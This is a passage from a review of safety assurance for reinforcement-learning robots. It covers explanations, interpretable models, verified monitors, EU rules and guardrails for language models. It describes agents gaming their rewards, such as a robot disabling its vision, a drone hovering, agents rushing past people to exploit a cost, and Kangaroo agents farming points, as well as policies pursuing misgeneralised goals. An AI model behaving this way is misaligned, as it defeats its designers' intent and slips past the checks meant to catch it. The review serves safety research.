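Explanations can also help the verification team choose tests. Jia and colleagues propose using *counterfactual examples*, small changes to an input that change the output, to measure how robust a model is. Suppose the vehicle steers left around an obstacle half a metre ahead. If changing one sensor reading by a centimetre makes it steer right, the team should run many trials from that position.

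After a failure, an explanation can suggest a cause. The vehicle may have spent more time in unsafe zones near the obstacle because the penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 100 steps in a zone, so it learned to escape through the zones. Or it may have had too little practice at starting so close. Jia and colleagues describe a method that finds the training examples with the most influence on one prediction. They applied it to a patient for whom two versions of their network gave different predictions. One version was trained with data from patients who had later needed their breathing tube back, and the other without it. A similar analysis of the vehicle might support one of the two causes. The engineers could then check that cause by retraining with more starts near the obstacle and repeating the 250 trials.

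Operators and accident investigators use explanations for different purposes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of an operator who asks a robot why it can't move to a certain place, partly to check that it will obey a safety rule. Accident investigators need to know why the robot acted as it did, perhaps months later. They can find out only if the robot recorded its sensor readings, the proposed and executed actions, and the exact version of the policy it was using.

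Retraining can make all this evidence out of date. Jia and colleagues say that engineers should produce new explanations whenever the model changes. Proofs can also become outdated. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes that changing a robot does not automatically trigger new verification, so the safety case may cite a proof about an older version.

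When developers use an explanation, the safety case usually contains what they produced with it, such as a new requirement or a test result, rather than the explanation. Operators and investigators rely on the explanation itself, so when it is meant for them, the safety case has to argue that it is good enough.

### An argument for the explanation itself

Ward and Habli provide a reusable argument for this purpose. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support it, engineers must show that they have the right method, the right context and the right format. The method must give the right kind of explanation and be faithful enough to the system. The context covers the time, the setting and the audience. For explanations of why the delivery robot has stopped, the argument could look like this:

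| Part of the claim | What it means here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The message names the limit that actually blocked the robot | A comparison of messages with the filter's log for every recorded stop |
| Time | The message appears within five seconds | Measured delays |
| Setting | The operator can read it in the corridor | A trial in the building |
| Audience | It goes to someone who is allowed to move the robot | The site's operating procedures |
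| Format | It is one sentence with a picture of the detected object | A test in which operators must spot wrong detections |

The last row is the hardest to fill. For example, Rieder and colleagues generate explanations of blocked actions that match their shield exactly, but they have not tested the explanations on users.

Ward and Habli use an eye-diagnosis system from DeepMind as an example. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians follow a similar sequence, so Ward and Habli count the system's logic as transparent, although neither network is transparent itself. They call this explanation faithful by definition because it is the structure of the system. It is faithful to the structure, but a clinician who agrees with the map still cannot tell which part of it led to the diagnosis.

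They also warn that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still mislead, because several very different explanations may fit equally well and all of them may miss the real cause. Their argument pattern is useful because engineers who follow it must state who needs an explanation and why. However, the pattern supports a claim about interpretability, and engineers still have to show in the wider safety case that the robot is safe.

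### Should high-stakes systems be readable from the start?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. Users may not know when the explanation is wrong.

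An explanation can predict every output correctly and still give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In the same way, a decision tree fitted to the delivery robot's behaviour might indicate that the robot slows down for people when the network is really reacting to open doors. The tree would predict correctly as long as people and open doors appeared together, but the robot would not slow down for someone standing in front of a closed door.

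Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

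There is a further argument from worst cases. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes measuring the largest difference between a model $f$ and a trusted reference model $f_0$ over a set of inputs $C$:

$$\max_{x \in C} D\left(f(x), f_0(x)\right)$$

For the delivery robot, this could be the largest difference between the speeds chosen by a new policy and an established controller. An interpretable structure makes this difference easier to compute. If both models are decision trees, each divides its inputs into boxes and gives a constant output within each box, so software can compare every pair of overlapping boxes. The comparison helps only if the established controller is safe.

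Jia and colleagues' results are good evidence against Rudin's position on accuracy. They compared six kinds of model on the ventilator data. Their best network had an AUROC of 0.923, so it would rank a patient who was ready above one who was not about 92% of the time. The figure was 83% for logistic regression, a simple interpretable model, and 81% for a decision tree. Jia and colleagues chose the network and added post-hoc explanations. Rudin would probably object that this again compares algorithms on a fixed dataset, without the improvements that understanding a simple model makes possible. That may be right, but those improvements can't be counted on to close a gap of almost ten points.

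Evidence from robotics supports both sides of this dispute. Decision trees matched neural networks on some of the control tasks described earlier, but on harder ones they did much worse or grew to thousands of nodes. Rudin's claim is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful measurements, so it applies better to a monitor that compares distances and speeds with limits than to a policy that works from camera images.

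### Can testing do the job instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make medical AI trustworthy or transparent in decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend thorough validation, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to reach those goals.

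Some of the evidence against explanations comes from RL. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It found 46 claims, across 11 papers, that used these maps to explain what an RL system was doing. Only three of the claims had any further or more direct experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim that RL programs learn to aim at gaps in the wall when playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The claim is based on saliency maps, which highlight the gaps that the programs often open. The researchers mirrored the wall to move the gap to the other side. If the claim were right, the highlighting should have followed the gap, but it did not. They recommend treating a saliency map as a source of hypotheses and testing each one by changing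 the game. Their experiments used simple games and older methods, but an engineer could apply the same test to the delivery robot by moving a person or closing a door.

Testing also has limits. If the delivery robot completes 1,000 independent trips without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, ten robots each making 100 trips a day would average three collisions a day. Jia and colleagues consider good measured performance necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody can fully specify in advance what a learned model should do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes a similar view of the most serious risks, but accepts that examining a model's internal workings cannot yet fully replace testing.

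Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what an explanation is supposed to support. If an explanation suggests that the robot ignores people who are sitting down, an engineer can test this with a seated person. If the robot fails the test, that failure is evidence whether or not the explanation was faithful. But if an engineer cites an explanation indicating that the robot always slows down for people as a reason to test less, the safety case depends on the explanation being right in every situation, including rare ones. None of the fidelity results described earlier comes close to supporting that.

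Certification experts had already pointed to this problem in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). They thought precise explanations could give an authority confidence in a system, but that there was still a lack of concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. Jia and colleagues favour explanations, but also conclude that they are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". An explanation of a neural policy is therefore best used to find faults, and a safety case should not rely on it to show that there are none.

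### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

A proof can support a claim about every possible case if the claim is narrow enough. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) gives such a proof for a monitor that supervises a robot working beside people. Rashid wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proof covers the same code that makes the decisions, which removes the risk that an engineer verifies one version and installs another.

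The monitor receives the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It works as follows:

1. Classify the distance as safe, warning or danger, using two thresholds.
2. Raise the risk to at least "warning" if the speed is too high, to at least "danger" if the force is too high, and to "emergency" if there is an emergency signal.
3. Continue if the risk is safe, slow down for a warning, make a protective stop for danger, and make an emergency stop for an emergency.

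Rashid proves three main theorems about the monitor: it always chooses an action that its policy allows at the current risk level, it lets the robot continue unrestricted only if that level is "safe", and it never chooses a more restrictive action than necessary. The monitor also gave the expected results in seven example situations, from an absent person to an emergency signal.

These theorems hold for every combination of readings and thresholds, which testing could not show. They therefore also hold for useless thresholds, such as a stopping distance of zero. Suppose an engineer sets the warning distance at 0.8 metres and the stopping distance at 0.5 metres, but the robot needs one metre to stop. The robot will reach the person even if it brakes as hard as it can from the moment of the warning, and the monitor will still have worked as specified.

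Rashid's proof does not cover the choice of thresholds or the accuracy of the sensors. The monitor also checks each moment separately, without predicting movement, and has not yet run on a physical robot. In a safety case, the proof would support the claim that the software applies its rules correctly. The engineer would need other evidence that the rules are strict enough and that the sensor readings are accurate.

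The monitor also gives a simple explanation by reporting the risk level along with the action. The explanation is faithful to the monitor's decision but brief. The report is the same whether a person is too close or the contact force is too high, so an operator would also need the reading that triggered the stop.

### Laws and standards in December 2026

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not take them beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Each machine must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators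 in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. The regulation therefore directly requires explanations, but it sets out no way to measure whether they are accurate.

An independent body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform safety functions. This gives manufacturers a reason to put a conventional filter around a learned policy, so that the filter performs the safety function instead of the policy. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a policy that stopped learning before it left the factory.

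For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires risk management, automatic logging, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. Users must be able to interpret the system's output, and its overseers must be able to interpret it correctly. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* points out that the Act sets no fidelity threshold for interpretation and specifies no way to check it.

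These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate. One reason for the delay is a lack of harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance. By October only one had appeared for AI systems, on quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release on the amendment that changed the dates promises no overlapping rules for machinery safety, so robot manufacturers' obligations will probably come mainly from machinery law.

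The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robot and another for the workplace around it. The 2025 editions of both parts include guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. They concentrate on protective stops, limits on speed and force, and the reliability of the components that enforce them. A runtime filter or monitor fits this approach more easily than an explanation of a policy does. The delivery robot would more likely come under separate standards for service robots or driverless trucks.

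*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2021, sets out voluntary principles for AI systems. A system should give reasons for its outputs, and those reasons should be understandable to its intended users and correctly reflect how the system works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. This last principle may matter most for robot safety. A delivery robot can follow it by reporting a wet floor and staying in the mail room, provided that it can detect when the floor is wet.

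## What constraints and explanations do for known AI safety problems

AI safety researchers had names for many of these failures well before the current generation of robots. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Four of the five bear directly on robots that learn by trial and error:

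- **Unsafe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Changed conditions.** Habits that work in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

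The fifth problem is how to supervise a system when its work takes too much time or money to check often. Later researchers added *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

### Unsafe exploration

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Constrained learning has the same problem, because the mop has to reach the outlet at least once, preferably in a simulator, before training can discourage it.

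A safety filter can block a dangerous action the first time a robot attempts it, but only if an engineer already knows about the danger. Gu and colleagues found similar requirements across methods for safe exploration. Some need a set of starting states known to be safe. Others need an existing baseline policy, which can limit how good the new policy becomes, and one needs an accurate model of the robot or a perfect tracking controller.

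Explanations help less at this stage, because a policy that still acts mostly at random has no strategy to explain. A person can watch and intervene, but Gu and colleagues consider this too much work for complex tasks. They suggest, but do not test, that the robot could reduce this work by asking for help, explaining its behaviour and making hesitant gestures when it is uncertain.

### Side effects

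A reward that covers only one task ignores the robot's other effects on its surroundings. As Amodei and colleagues note, a robot may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a small test of this, based on a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent earns reward only for reaching its goal. A separate performance score, which doesn't affect the reward, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.

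A cost function that penalizes boxes in corners would solve this problem, but designers could write one only if they already knew about the box. A constraint can also replace one harm with another. For example, a limit on body contact made Sony's six-legged robot swing its legs faster. A filter has the same weaknesses because it checks only the limits it has been given.

It would be convenient to have one general penalty for disturbing the environment, which would cover harms that nobody had listed. Amodei and colleagues considered several versions and found problems with each:

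- A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes made by other people. It might put back every chair that a visitor moved.
- A comparison with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this. But suddenly doing nothing can be harmful too, for example while carrying a heavy box.
- Both versions depend on how the software describes the world. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, and unchanging if it only records that the fan is on.
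- The designers could instead penalise influence, so that the robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One formal measure counts how much information the robot's choices carry about what happens next. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty might even encourage the robot to break a vase, since it could then no longer influence whether the vase breaks.

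A readable policy can help in a limited way. If a decision tree tests only the distances to walls and people, an engineer can see that it doesn't account for vases. But someone has to think of vases first, because the tree doesn't show which objects are missing from it.

### Reward hacking

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, and designers have to change what they reward. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule, and designers have to fix the bug or enforce the rule. Constraints are a natural remedy for missing rules but help much less with a flawed reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy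 every safety constraint and still hack its reward.

In another example from the textbook, a drone earns reward for providing coverage and collects it by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously low. Requiring a minimum battery level would prevent the dangerous drain, but the drone could still hover over the same few users until it neared that level, recharge, and return to them. It would be safer but still not do what its designers wanted.

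Constraints learned from demonstrations may rule out some loopholes that nobody wrote down, provided the expert could have used them and didn't. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its method can prevent reward hacking.

A test passed by one policy is also weak evidence about how a more capable successor will behave. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, so extrapolating from less capable agents would not have predicted the change.

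Software can search for reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Their countermeasures made it up to 54.6% less frequent in controlled conditions. They expect more difficulty in practice, partly because of false alarms.

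### Exploiting the cost

A cost can have loopholes too, because Lagrangian training optimises it together with the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot runs at ten time steps per second and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a person. It passes someone standing by the wall and comes within 0.3 metres at the closest point, so it travels 0.8 metres inside the half-metre zone. At 0.4 metres per second, this takes two seconds and incurs a cost of 20. At 1.2 metres per second, it takes two-thirds of a second and incurs a cost of about 7. With a limit of 10, the robot may rush past people but may not pass them slowly, which is the opposite of what the designer intended.

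Multiplying each step's cost by the square of the speed fixes this, giving a total of 3.2 for the slow pass and 9.6 for the fast one. Multiplying by the speed alone gives 8 for both, because a robot that drives three times as fast spends a third of the time in the zone. An engineer can find the fault in the original cost by hand because the cost is readable. A graph of total cost during training would not show it, since the cost would fall as the robot learned to rush. The textbook recommends recording real task results separately from the reward, and the same should apply to costs. For this robot, a record of its closest distance to each person and its speed at that moment would reveal the problem.

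Learned signals are harder to check by hand. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which agents played Atari games using learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave credit for being close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth under a suspect's window without catching him.

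A learned cost could fail similarly by giving low values to situations that only look safe. SafeDojo's policy met its limit on predicted cost but still had collisions, which may be due to ordinary prediction error. But training against an imperfect predictor tends to favour actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, so the errors are likely to become harmful.

### Changed conditions

In Gao and colleagues' examples, a robot may recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another. If several things change at once, it is hard to tell which caused a failure.

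A policy can fail even when conditions become easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had learned. People coped with the changes, but the agents' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. The researchers conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts. The title is too broad for an experiment on arcade games, but the test is a good one for robots. For example, a delivery robot that copes with a crowded corridor should also be tested in an empty one.

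Constrained learning offers little protection here, because its limit applies to average cost under the training conditions. A filter can protect a policy in situations that did not occur in training, as long as the filter's model still holds. That model failed when the race car lost tyre grip. An explanation might reveal the shortcut beforehand, so that engineers would know what to change in their tests.

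### A capable policy with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem by two conditions. The policy earns little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there still looks like the pursuit of some goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a recorded run. The left side is the probability of $\tau$ averaged over agents with various goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over unoptimised policies. In a new building, a robot that drives in circles has lost its capability, while one that drives smoothly past the right office and stops at the wrong one has kept its capability but misgeneralised its goal.

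The experiments used video games. In CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

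The delivery robot could make the first mistake if every office in its simulator were at the end of a corridor. A filter would still keep it from hitting anyone on the way to the wrong door. That protection is useful because a capable policy with a wrong goal may do more damage than an incompetent one, as Langosco and colleagues argue. But driving to the wrong door breaks no distance or speed limit, so neither the filter nor the training cost would detect the mistake. If that door led to an isolation ward, only a limit that explicitly excluded the ward would keep the robot out.

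More varied training is the obvious remedy, but engineers need to know which features to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), by contrast, found that shape usually had more influence in its mazes. Engineers therefore can't rely on a general rule to predict which feature a network will learn to follow.

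Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal object or on two in succession, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. The agents' choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Agents trained on a second goal still showed some preference for features of the first. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. Engineers could use such predictions to spot unwanted preferences before deployment, but so far the predictions cover only toy mazes with a few shapes and colours.

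*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) takes another approach, in which the agent asks an expert for help when a situation seems unfamiliar. This depends on the agent noticing that the situation is unfamiliar, and a corridor with an office halfway along it may not look unusual to the agent.

### Wrong goals found by inspection

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of a readable policy exposing a wrong goal. Its agents, called SCoBots, first turn the screen into a list of objects with positions and colours, then calculate relations between them, such as distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER converts the network into a decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and conventional image-based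 networks on nine Atari games, with three training runs for each version.

The Pong tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent was programmed to follow the ball, so its height and the ball's had a correlation above 99%. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. SCoBots and conventional networks both fell to the level of random play. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs and retrained, the new agents could play both versions of the game.

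Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For the conventional networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track in Pong. The maps were not necessarily wrong, since the ball may have had some effect on the output, but they could not show how the network used each object. The tree was more specific, but it described only the SCoBot. The similar weakness in the conventional networks became clear only when they were tested on the altered game. Atrey and colleagues recommended the same combination of hypothesis and experiment for Breakout.

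In Kangaroo, the problem was that agents exploited the reward. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Conventional networks and ordinary SCoBots both scored fairly well without completing the level. With an extra reward for getting closer to the joey, the SCoBots completed it every time. The tree was less important for finding this problem, because anyone who watched the game or counted completed levels would have seen it.

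These results may be harder to repeat on a robot. SCoBots read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, whereas a robot has to find them in camera images. The people who found the fault in Pong had also designed the system.

### Can other people recognise a goal?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 members of the public. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with one of four kinds of explanation, then tried to identify which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

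| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with it. Their very confident answers were less accurate than guesses, though there were only 48 of these. This is further evidence against judging an explanation by how helpful people find it.

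Of the agents in this study, the one that tried to lose a life is the most like a dangerous robot. Participants who saw a saliency map most often answered that it wanted to eat dots. The reward forecast worked best, with 50.5% correct answers, but only because this was the one agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. A real wrong goal would seldom be so obvious. Engineers might well do better than participants in a 14-minute online survey, some of whom found the instructions confusing. But the participants chose from four options that included the right answer, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such list.

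An explanation that forecasts reward from the critic's estimates could also describe a goal that the policy does not pursue. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value a particular location.

### From robots to conversations

Language models also act step by step in a changing situation, so a robot's runtime filter might be a good pattern for a chatbot's, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. They argue that most existing safeguards either improve a model's average behaviour through training or judge its replies one at a time. But a conversation can go wrong gradually, through replies that are each acceptable on their own. Robotics has methods for keeping a whole sequence of actions within limits, including safe sets,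 shields, lookahead and fallback actions.

They define the permitted actions in state $s$ much as a robot's filter would:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : f(s,a,\xi) \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } \xi \in \Xi \,\}$$

The function $f$ gives the next state, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe set, and $\xi$ stands for everything unpredictable, within some range $\Xi$. For the delivery robot, an engineer can fill in each term. The state contains distances and speeds, $f$ is the physics of braking, and $\Xi$ covers people walking at any speed up to some maximum. In a conversation, the state includes what the user is feeling, and $f$ has to predict how the user will react. No sensor measures distress, and no formula predicts a user's reaction as one does braking distance. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a reply that supports one user may upset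 another.

The Grounded Observer, a system by Ramnauth and colleagues, uses scores as proxies for qualities such as frustration and empathy. In their example, software rates a user's frustration at 0.82 out of 1, which triggers a rule that the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy. If a reply scores 0.21, the observer rejects it before the user sees it and has the model generate another. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the rule allows a shortfall of 0.05, but fails if it allows only 0.01.

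The meaning of an empathy score of 0.50 depends on the scoring software, whereas the half-metre limit is the same distance whatever instrument measures it. Asking for new replies until one passes could also select for wording that scores well without being kind, which would be small-scale reward hacking.

The researchers have used versions of the system for small talk, for conversation practice in the homes of autistic adults, and for calming upset children at a school. Some of the most useful checks relied on things that are relatively easy to detect. The home robot skipped its session if its camera detected several people in the room and its microphone picked up a conversation. At the school, a second observer decided when the robot should change activity or stay silent. In small talk, instructions to the model had not prevented a drift towards long, informative answers, but the observer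 limited it. Ramnauth and colleagues present these deployments as proof that the design can work in practice, but not that it works better than the alternatives. They also state that the design has no formal guarantee and may fail silently when it cannot detect a user's emotions or the social context.

The architecture is therefore the main part that transfers: a separate check before each action, rules that operators can change without retraining the model, and a fallback. The proofs need a model of what happens next, so they don't carry over. Choosing a fallback is also difficult. Silence can help an overwhelmed child, but it could be dangerous for someone who has just hinted at suicide. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest looking ahead by having a language model simulate the user's likely replies, but the check would then be only as good as the simulation.

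The methods should transfer better to language models that operate software. Ramnauth and colleagues describe systems that compare a model's planned actions with rules written in code and block any action that breaks a rule. Whether a command would delete a file or send a payment is usually a matter of fact, so a program can check it as reliably as it checks a robot's speed against a limit. As with the robot, these systems can only enforce rules that someone has already written.
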